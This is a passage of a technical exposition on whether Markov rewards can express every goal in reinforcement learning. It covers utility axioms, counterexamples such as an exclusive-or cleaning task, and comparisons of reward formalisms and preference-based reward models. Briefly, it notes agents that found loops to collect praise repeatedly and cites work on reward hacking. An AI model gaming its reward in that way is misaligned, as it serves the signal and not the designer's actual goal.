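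They proved that Alice's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when she can assign each history a number, called its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

These four axioms already provide a reward of a kind. As Bowling and colleagues point out, the designer can reward each step with the change in utility that it brings:

reward for a step = utility of the history with the step − utility of the history before it

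If the empty history has a utility of 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But without a further condition they may not be Markov, because each one may depend on everything that has happened so far. Computing a reward can therefore require a complete memory.

### A fifth axiom about delay

Bowling and colleagues call this condition temporal γ-indifference. Write t for a single step, and t·A for the option in which t happens first and A follows. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, whatever A and B are, Alice is indifferent between two lotteries:

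1/(1 + γ(t)) × (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) × B

∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) × (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) × A

The fractions are probabilities, and ∼ means "is exactly as good as". If γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses between A and B, with one of the two delayed by a step. The axiom then requires Alice not to mind which one is delayed.

The condition is easier to read in terms of utilities. Taking the expected utility of each side, multiplying by 1 + γ(t) and rearranging gives

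u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step in front of two options multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). This can shrink or remove the difference, but cannot reverse it.

The reward follows from the same equation. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Conversely, preferences that come from such a reward satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues proved this equivalence as their main theorem and formalised it in the proof-checking language Lean.

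Alice's preferences determine the discount factor as well as the reward. If a step has a utility of 1 and the same step twice in a row has a utility of 1.9, then 1.9 = 1 + γ(t) × 1, so γ(t) is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such utilities by searching for the probabilities at which Alice becomes indifferent.

Letting the discount factor vary makes some additional tasks possible. The rule against vacuuming a wet floor has no scalar Markov reward with a fixed discount factor. Suppose, however, that Alice uses these rewards:

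| | vacuum | mop |
|---|---|---|
| morning | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| afternoon | 0 | 0 |
| evening | −1 | 1 |

The discount factor is 0.1 after vacuuming in the afternoon and 0.9 after every other job. The four acceptable policies then have values between 0.45 and 4.83, and the four unacceptable ones between −4.83 and −0.45, so the rule passes the range criterion. The evening's job hardly counts if the robot vacuumed in the afternoon, so the discount factor partly substitutes for memory. Exclusive or still fails, because the policy improvement argument against it also works with varying discount factors.

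Two earlier sets of axioms lead to similar results. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add memorylessness to the four classical axioms, which means that Alice's ranking of possible futures from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Each step then has a reward and a positive factor that multiplies everything later. Unlike a discount factor, this factor may exceed 1. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the factor at 1, so rewards add up.

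Pitis adds three axioms to the classical four and also arrives at a discount factor that depends on the state and action. He argues that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference we might consider rational.

### Testing the cases against the axioms

The table lists the assumptions each earlier task breaks. Its middle column shows whether Alice could rank the policies by the expected utility of whole histories.

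| Task | Expected utility of histories? | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| each job in exactly one state | yes | temporal γ-indifference |
| never turning round | yes | temporal γ-indifference |
| limiting the chance of a low total | yes | temporal γ-indifference |
| an even mix of three moves | no | independence |
| best worst score | no | independence |
| most apples, with at least 3 pears | no | independence and continuity |
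| safety first, then parcels | no | continuity |
| behaviour in an unvisited state | no | not a preference over histories |
| being able to return, in any house | no | not a preference over histories |

For exclusive or, let A be mopping in the evening and B vacuuming in the evening. After a morning of vacuuming, Alice prefers A. The morning's step cannot have reversed the order, so A must have the higher utility on its own. After a morning of mopping she prefers B, so B must have the higher utility, which is a contradiction. (Bowling and colleagues carry out this test with only one of the two morning actions, which is not enough to produce the contradiction.)

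In the patrolling and two-gamble tasks, an earlier step reverses Alice's preference between two later options. The patrolling robot can enter cell 1 clockwise from cell 0 or anticlockwise from cell 2, and Alice's preferred next move depends on the direction. With the two gambles, the right second choice depends on how the first gamble turned out. Alice can still rank the policies by expected utility, for example by giving a utility of 1 to every history with a total of at least 2.

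Risk aversion does not always break independence. Ranking policies by the expected square root of the total satisfies independence, because the square root is a utility function. Ranking them by the average minus a multiple of the variance violates it. If the multiple is 4, a certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 0 scores 0, but a fair coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. Under independence, the toss should rank above a certain 0. Bowling and colleagues classify a task with a variance penalty as a violation of temporal γ-indifference, but such a penalty breaks independence too.

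Independence implies that a lottery is never better than the best of its possible results. Alice breaks this rule in a single round of rock, paper, scissors if she prefers the even mix to each of the three moves. Over several rounds, whether she breaks it depends on why she wants the mix. If she only wants variety, a utility of histories can express her preference, but it favours a fixed sequence of moves over the even mix. If she rejects the fixed sequence because an opponent could predict it, she cares about the probabilities themselves, which no utility of histories can capture.

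Ranking policies by their worst score fails in the same way. In the orchard, if the scores are expected totals, a coin toss between picking only apples and picking only pears has a higher worst score than either policy alone. If Alice instead averages the worst total from each run, she is using a utility of histories and breaks only temporal γ-indifference.

A constraint can break both independence and continuity. Suppose she wants as many apples as possible but at least 3 pears. Picking apples 70% of the time yields 7 apples and 3 pears, so she prefers it to picking only pears. Now mix each of these policies, half and half, with picking only apples. The first mix yields 8.5 apples and 1.5 pears, and the second yields 5 of each. Only the second has enough pears, so her preference reverses, which violates independence. Continuity requires some lottery between the 70% policy and picking only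 apples to be exactly as good as picking only pears. But any such lottery yields fewer than 3 pears, however small the chance of only apples, so she likes it less than picking only pears. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example with four histories.

Lexicographic priorities break only continuity, as in the example of the delivery robot. Subramani and colleagues prove that once policies can randomise, no numerical score of any kind can reproduce such a ranking, even one that ignores expected values. Applied to the delivery robot, the proof runs as follows:

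1. For almost every level of risk, the robot can deliver different numbers of parcels, so each such level needs at least two different scores.
2. All scores for a lower risk must lie above all scores for a higher one. The levels therefore occupy separate intervals on the number line.
3. Each interval contains a fraction, a ratio of whole numbers, that no other interval contains.
4. There are more levels of risk than fractions, because the levels form a continuous range and one can number the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on. So the intervals cannot all exist.

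The last two tasks in the table break assumptions that come before the axioms. Bowling and colleagues assume that Alice prefers one policy to another when, from some number of steps onwards, she always prefers the histories it produces. Charge–return and charge–clean produce the same history, so under this assumption she cannot prefer either. In the example with the two houses, entering the storeroom and staying there also produces the same history in both, but Alice likes it in only one of them. Bowling and colleagues state goals without reference to the environment, so those goals cannot express this difference.

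### Why exclusive or can also look like a failure of independence

Bowling and colleagues trace the exclusive-or case to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, while Miura suggests that acceptable sets can be seen as violating independence. This cannot be true of every acceptable set, because when a set has a scalar Markov reward, its preferences satisfy all the axioms. In the exclusive-or case, as explained earlier, independence fails if the options are visitation frequencies but not if they are whole histories.

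With a fixed discount factor, temporal γ-indifference implies that

u(vacuum–mop) − u(vacuum–vacuum) = u(mop–mop) − u(mop–vacuum)

because both sides equal the same difference between evening jobs, discounted by the same factor. Rearranging shows that a coin toss between the two acceptable policies must have the same expected utility as one between the two unacceptable policies. Alice prefers the first toss, so over whole histories she breaks the axiom about delay.

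If the options are visitation frequencies, the two coin tosses are the same option. Additivity over time is then built into the description of the options, so Alice's preferences can only violate independence. The preference for an even mix in a single round violates independence under both descriptions, because there are no earlier steps to ignore.

### A comparison of 17 ways to specify objectives

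The axioms show what a Markov reward cannot express, but not how the alternatives compare. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 of these alternatives, which they call formalisms. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. Some pairs cannot be ordered because each formalism can produce a ranking that the other cannot.

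In the exclusive-or ranking, the two acceptable policies tie for first place and the two unacceptable ones tie below them. Fourteen of the formalisms can express it. The exceptions are:

- Markov rewards
- regularised objectives, such as rewards with an entropy bonus
- long-run average rewards, because the robot spends half its time in each state and its average is again a morning term plus an evening term

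Subramani and colleagues show directly how three formalisms succeed. A reward machine can remember the previous job. Linear temporal logic can state that whichever job the robot does, the other comes next. A nonlinear function of the value also works. Suppose Alice gives 1 for vacuuming in the morning and for mopping in the evening, and −1 for the other two combinations. She then ranks policies by the absolute value of their total:

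| Policy | Value | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| vacuum–mop | 10 | 10 |
| mop–vacuum | −10 | 10 |
| vacuum–vacuum | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| mop–mop | −0.53 | 0.53 |

The other eleven can express everything that at least one of these three can.

A direct ranking of all policies is at the top of the comparison because it can express any task by definition, but it gives an agent nothing simpler to compute. Subramani and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general. Some formalisms reach their full expressiveness only under unrealistic conditions. A function of several expected totals can express any function of the visitation frequencies, but the proof uses a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 40,000 rewards for 100 states and four actions. A function of the return from a single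 run can express any function of whole histories, but the proof encodes each infinite history as one real number, which a computer with finite precision cannot store.

More practical formalisms each fail to express different preferences. Long-run averages are unaffected by anything that happens only at the beginning. A linear temporal logic formula is either true or false of each history, so it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order if the environment is also deterministic. Reward machines cannot make sudden distinctions between nearly identical policies. Suppose a robot leaves its dock for good with some fixed probability at each step, and Alice wants this probability to be zero but considers all other probabilities equally bad. Temporal logic can express this as "the robot never leaves". Under a reward machine, a tiny change in the probability changes the value only slightly,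 so the value cannot drop to a fixed lower level as soon as the probability is positive.

The comparison covers only policies without memory, and adding memory changes its order. For memoryless policies, ranking by visitation frequencies comes near the top, well above reward machines. When policies have memory, a reward machine can separate the two coins in the exclusive-or example, which no ranking of visitation frequencies can do.

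### Whether the counterexamples refute the reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis covers all goals and purposes, so a single goal that no reward can express would refute it. Researchers disagree about what counts as a goal and what a reward may depend on.

Under Bowling and colleagues' interpretation, the hypothesis holds for exactly those goals that satisfy the five axioms, so they neither affirm nor reject it in general. They exclude the example of the unvisited state because they think goals concern outcomes. They also object to defining goals as sets of policies, because an agent would then do little more than carry out a policy that someone had already chosen. This objection is weaker when Alice describes the set by a rule, such as "do both jobs every day", because the robot still has to work out which policies follow the rule.

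A common defence is that the counterexamples define the state too narrowly. Sutton's formulation lets the reward depend on more than the states that Abel and colleagues fixed in 2021. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does, including a record of past events. Once the state includes the previous job, the exclusive-or task satisfies temporal γ-indifference. In principle, a Markov reward can then express every task that satisfies the four classical axioms, because the designer can record the entire history and reward each change in utility.

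But this defence weakens the hypothesis. If the state may include the entire history, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that goals satisfy the classical axioms. It no longer implies that a designer can find a reward for the states she actually has.

A fuller state also helps with only some of the tasks. If Alice records in the state whether the storeroom door locks, one reward works in both houses. Recording past events doesn't help with the unvisited state or with an even mix in a single round of rock, paper, scissors. In those two cases, defenders of the hypothesis have to deny that such preferences are goals, or argue that Alice should express them differently.

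In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question whether all goals should satisfy the axioms. One of their examples concerns completeness. The philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed whether values such as happiness and justice may be incomparable. Having no preference between two options differs from finding them equally good. If two options are equally good, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other, but if they are incomparable, the improved one may still not be better. A reward function gives every policy a value, so it makes every pair of policies comparable. When Alice had no opinion on vacuum–vacuum, for instance, the reward that separated her other policies ranked it highest.

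Their objection to independence refers to a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option, so independence requires the same choice in both pairs.

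Bowling and colleagues respond to this kind of evidence by distinguishing people's behavior from their goals. On this view, someone who makes the Allais choices may be pursuing a consistent goal badly. The reply is less convincing if the person still endorses both choices after seeing the conflict.

Abel and colleagues do not conclude that reward should be abandoned. They note that "dogma" sounds harsher than they intend, and that the hypothesis has led to many of the field's best-known results and algorithms. They recommend that designers learn what the axioms require, check whether a particular goal satisfies them, and consider other ways to describe the goal if it doesn't.

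Abel and Ho treat reward as a language in which rewards are the form of a goal and preferences over behaviour are its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that rank all policies in the same way have the same meaning. The counterexamples are preferences that the language of Markov rewards cannot express, just as some sentences have no equivalent in a simple logic. Markov rewards can still be worth using because they are easy to compute with, particularly in dynamic programming.

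Abel and Ho compare 11 such languages and list long-run average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but the results of Subramani and colleagues contradict this. Long-run averages can express some rankings that discounted Markov rewards cannot, but they can't express a preference between two routes to the same place if the agent then stays there forever.

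## When the failure matters to someone designing a reward

A designer may reply that she needs only one acceptable policy, not a reward for the whole acceptable set. She can make any deterministic policy optimal by giving 0 for every action it would take and −1 for every other action. Skalse and Abate accept this, calling the question of whether a reward can express a task "rather trivial" when the task is just a single deterministic policy.

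### Rewarding one acceptable policy

The construction cannot control which actions a policy specifies for states the robot never visits. In the night-time example, charge–return and charge–clean both earn 0, so both are optimal. The construction also requires at least one acceptable policy that is deterministic and needs no memory. When Alice wants a minimum share each of rock, paper and scissors, no such policy is acceptable.

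In the exclusive-or example, Alice accepts both vacuum–mop and mop–vacuum, but any reward that makes vacuum–mop the only optimal policy ranks mop–vacuum last. With this construction, vacuum–mop is worth 0, vacuum–vacuum −4.737, mop–mop −5.263 and mop–vacuum −10. If the robot finds the best policy, Alice gets one she accepts, but the ranking matters if training stops early. Suppose the robot starts with mop–vacuum and training gradually changes its behavior. At each job, it tosses a new weighted coin to decide whether to follow vacuum–mop or mop–vacuum.

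| Chance of acting as vacuum–mop would | Value | Days with both jobs done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 100% |
| 0.25 | −7.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | −5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | −2.5 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The value rises throughout training, but the robot gets worse at Alice's task before it gets better. If training stops before the end, the robot does both jobs on fewer days than it did at the start.

The ranking also matters if circumstances change. Suppose the neighbours object to vacuuming in the morning, so the robot has to mop then instead. Mop–vacuum would still satisfy Alice, but mop–mop scores 4.737 points higher under the reward, so the robot mops twice a day.

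### Training that misses the optimum

Skalse and Abate argue that, because training rarely finds the best policy in fields such as robotics, a reward is robust only if it ranks all policies correctly. Subramani and colleagues claim more cautiously that such a reward is more likely to provide an effective training signal than one that only gets the best policy right.

The cautious version is easier to defend. Alice needs the right order only among policies at which training might stop, and a mistake in ranking two terrible policies may never affect her. The right ranking also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn well. Abel and colleagues distinguish reward's role in defining the task from its role in providing "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task can rank every policy correctly and still give an untrained agent almost nothing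 to learn from.

The single-policy reply therefore holds when the designer can reliably find the optimum, expects the environment to stay the same and doesn't mind which acceptable policy she gets. The household robot meets the first condition, because dynamic programming solves such a small problem exactly. But Alice gains little from writing a reward for it, because she has to know what an acceptable policy does in every state to write one, and she could program the robot to do that directly.

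Sometimes Alice can choose one option without writing out the whole policy. For the robot that must never turn round on its ring of cells, a reward of 1 for each clockwise move makes "always clockwise" the only optimal policy. But this means Alice has chosen the direction herself. If the robot also has parcels to deliver and would reach them sooner by going anticlockwise, the reward discourages it from doing so, even though she would have been happy to let it choose.

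### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Many designers train a reward model instead of writing a reward by hand. They show people pairs of runs, ask which is better, and train the model to predict the answers. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues used such a model to teach a simulated agent to do backflips. Subramani and colleagues cite this experiment and point out that many reward models take a single step as input and return a number, which assumes that a Markov reward can express the task.

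The usual way to connect rewards to answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) calls a standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If G(A) and G(B) are the discounted sums of rewards in two runs, the model predicts:

Pr(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[G(A) − G(B)]))

Equal reward sums give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Designers fit the rewards by minimising the cross-entropy loss, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the person's actual answer. A confident correct prediction has a loss near 0, and a 50% prediction has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693.

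Suppose Alice compares runs of the vacuuming and mopping robot. On its fixed schedule, each deterministic policy produces only one run. She prefers both vacuum–mop and mop–vacuum to vacuum–vacuum and to mop–mop, which are the four answers her task implies.

Let x be the amount by which a run's total rises if the robot mops rather than vacuums in the evenings. Vacuum–mop then leads vacuum–vacuum by x, but mop–vacuum trails mop–mop by x. The total loss on these two comparisons is

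ln(1 + e^(−x)) + ln(1 + e^x) = ln(2 + e^x + e^(−x))

This is smallest at x = 0, where it is ln 4, or 0.693 per comparison. The other two comparisons lead to the same result for the mornings. The best-fitting reward therefore gives all four policies the same value, so the predicted probability is 50% in every comparison. Repeating the questions does not help, and neither does using a larger neural network whose only input is the current state and action.

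The result can be worse if Alice answers some questions more often than others. Suppose she compares vacuum–mop with vacuum–vacuum three times as often as she compares mop–vacuum with mop–mop, and makes the other two comparisons as often as each other. The best fit is now x = ln 3, which favours mopping in the evening. Mop–mop then ties with vacuum–mop for first place, although Alice rejected mop–mop every time she saw it.

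A designer could easily mistake this failure for careless answers, because random answers would also produce a loss of about 0.693. One way to tell the two apart is to give the reward model the previous job as an input. With a reward of 1 for each change of job, the acceptable runs lead by 9 points, so the model assigns a probability of 99.99% to each of Alice's answers. If the answers were random, the extra input would not improve predictions of new answers.

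### What an approximate reward can lose

Skalse and Abate conclude that reward-learning methods will often rest on a false assumption, since most of them fit a scalar Markov reward. They leave open how much a designer loses by using such a reward for a task it cannot express exactly. In the exclusive-or example, the reward can be useless, because a reward that values all policies equally gives the robot no guidance.

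The failure is milder for the rule against vacuuming a wet floor. Four policies are acceptable and four are unacceptable, so Alice can make 16 comparisons between them. The best-fitting rewards discourage mopping in the morning, encourage it equally strongly in the evening, and do neither in the afternoon. With large enough rewards, the model predicts Alice's answers almost perfectly in 12 of the 16 comparisons. In the other four, it gives each possible answer a 50% probability. Those four compare each of two acceptable policies, never mopping and mopping all day, with each of two policies that break the rule.

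The average loss approaches 0.173. The two highest-valued policies vacuum in the morning, do either job in the afternoon and mop in the evening. Both are acceptable, so a robot that fully maximises this reward follows Alice's rule even though the reward cannot express it. The size of the loss therefore depends on where the conflicting comparisons fall in the ranking, and here they involve only policies in the middle.

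### Praise that depends on the learner's habits

A person can give an agent numerical feedback as it acts, instead of comparing finished runs. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether such feedback works like a fixed reward. They asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green cells. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

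The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and fixed its movements in advance. In the first two episodes it behaved as described. In the third it always followed the "alright" route, a detour that avoided the green cells. The first step of that episode was therefore the same action in the same cell for everyone, but the feedback differed:

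| Route in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| bad: straight through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| alright: a detour around them | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| good: the shortest route around them | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to reward the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and to punish it otherwise. Responses varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 points in every group. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other.

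No function of state and action can reproduce this pattern. The dog's task does have a suitable Markov reward, such as −1 per step and a large penalty for entering a green cell, but the participants' feedback did not match it.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = value of taking it once and then following the current policy − value of following the current policy throughout

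Suppose three actions lead to totals of 0, 5 and 8. The middle action has an advantage of 5 for a learner that usually takes the worst action, 0 for one that takes the middle one, and −3 for one that takes the best. This explains why the same step can earn praise and later punishment. It doesn't explain the whole experiment, because the "alright" dog's step should have received about 0, but participants gave it −18.3 on average.

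Treating such feedback as a reward can produce strange behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents found loops that let them collect praise repeatedly. They also demonstrated a problem with TAMER, an earlier method that uses feedback to estimate a fixed reward for each action. They taught a robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one more reward for staying, it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the robot's estimate for staying.

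Their own method, COACH, uses feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any praise makes an action more likely. One of the researchers used it to teach a robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, such as following a ball or going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones. Results from a single expert trainer are weak evidence for comparing the methods, but the example of unlearning shows that misinterpreting feedback can damage learning even when the task has a suitable reward.

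### Learning rewards with memory or several criteria

Recent reward models often take a sequence of steps as input instead of a single step. *PrefMoE* (2026) attributes this shift to the fact that people often judge timing and consistency across a whole run. It says most such models still fit one reward, as if all the answers came from a single coherent source, and instead uses several expert components to represent different criteria. This can help when people disagree about what matters, but it isn't enough for a rule such as "at least 3 apples and at least 3 pears", which requires the agent to meet a separate threshold for each fruit.

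Another approach gives the reward model an explicit memory. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use a finite automaton, a device with a fixed set of memory states like those of a reward machine. In one of their grid worlds, an agent has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a better pickaxe, and mine iron for a sword, in that order. The method works as follows:

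1. The automaton counts how many subgoals each run completed in the right order.
2. A score combines this count with the distance to the next subgoal, giving the count much more weight.
3. The scores decide which of two runs is better.
4. A reward model learns from these comparisons, using both the environment's state and the automaton's state.
5. A standard algorithm trains the agent on the learned reward.

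Alinejad and colleagues tested this in six environments, including a simulated warehouse with a 12-dimensional state. They report that the agents learned effective policies and often outperformed agents with reward machines. Some of the advantage may come from the distance term, since the reward machine in the comparison gave only a reward for each completed subgoal and a small penalty for each step.

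They also prove that the learned policy is close to optimal, but the theorem assumes much of what a designer would want to know. It assumes that some reward on the combined state can reproduce the right ranking of runs, and the exclusive-or example raises the question of whether one can. It also assumes that the learned totals are numerically close to the true ones for most runs. Comparisons alone cannot ensure this, because doubling every reward leaves every comparison unchanged. Finally, an automaton, not people, supplied the comparisons, so someone had to know in advance what the agent should remember.

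Other researchers try to infer the memory from behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) learns reward machines from incomplete observations of an optimal policy, without seeing the rewards or the machine's states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also do without labels for which events have occurred. They prove what data are sufficient and let the learner request longer versions of particular runs. They demonstrate the method in grid worlds.

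In the household robot example, Alice's behaviour can show that her task involves memory. If she mops on some evenings and vacuums on others, always choosing the job she did not do that morning, the time of day alone cannot explain her choices. But if she vacuums every morning and mops every evening, the time of day explains her choices completely, and a learner has no reason to suspect that memory is involved.

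### A wrong reward or no right one

Designers often choose a bad reward when a good one exists. Suppose Alice wants her robot to vacuum in the morning and mop in the evening, and accepts no other policy. She rewards it for the water it uses, which gives it 1 each time it mops. Mopping both morning and evening is then worth 10, while the policy she wants is worth only 4.737. She can fix this by changing the reward values. If she instead wants rock, paper and scissors each played at least a minimum share of the time, no reward values will work, and she has to change the form of the objective.

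The two problems can look alike, because in both the agent earns a high reward for behaviour that the designer rejects. Repeated corrections can help distinguish them. If Alice penalises rock because the agent always plays it, the agent may switch to always playing paper. If she then penalises paper, it may switch to scissors. Such a cycle may mean that no suitable reward exists, or only that her adjustments are poor. In a small, known environment, the linear program can determine whether such a reward exists for deterministic policies.

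*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) separates repairing a badly chosen reward from learning with a wrong model of human preferences. To study only the repair, it simulates people who prefer the complete run with the larger sum of true rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* also uses preferences generated from a known reward. Such tests help compare methods, but if the true reward is Markov, they cannot show what happens when no Markov reward fits.

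A reward model can also fail when the right reward exists. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in a simulated box-closing task, the standard Bradley–Terry fit did not identify the steps that mattered. A model that used a transformer, a neural network that reads sequences, distinguished more clearly between steps but still differed substantially from the true reward. Better training methods can help with this problem, but they cannot make a Markov reward express exclusive or.

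### Scoring a whole transcript

Developers of language models often give one score to a complete answer or conversation, so the score can depend on how its parts fit together. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out the drawback that the best next action may then depend on the entire past. This is often acceptable for a language model, because it reads the preceding text before it chooses each word.

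Suppose an editor accepts either British or American spelling as long as a text is consistent. If the score for each word depended only on the word and its position, this would be another exclusive-or task. A scorer who reads the whole text can instead give 1 for consistent spelling and 0 otherwise.

The problem can return if the model loses access to part of the text. An agent that writes a book over many sessions might keep only brief notes on the earlier chapters. If the notes do not say which spelling those chapters used, the agent cannot know which choice is consistent, even if the scorer reads the entire book.

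A score for each transcript also cannot express every preference about how often something happens. Subramani and colleagues prove this for the goal of making a particular history occur with at least a certain probability, with no preference for exceeding it. Suppose a developer wants a model to recommend a doctor in at least half of its answers to some question, and is indifferent between policies that do. If transcripts with the recommendation score higher on average, recommending a doctor every time scores higher than doing so half the time, and if they don't, the model has no incentive to reach half. The same limit applies to preferences about the variety of a model's answers, which can't be judged from a single transcript.
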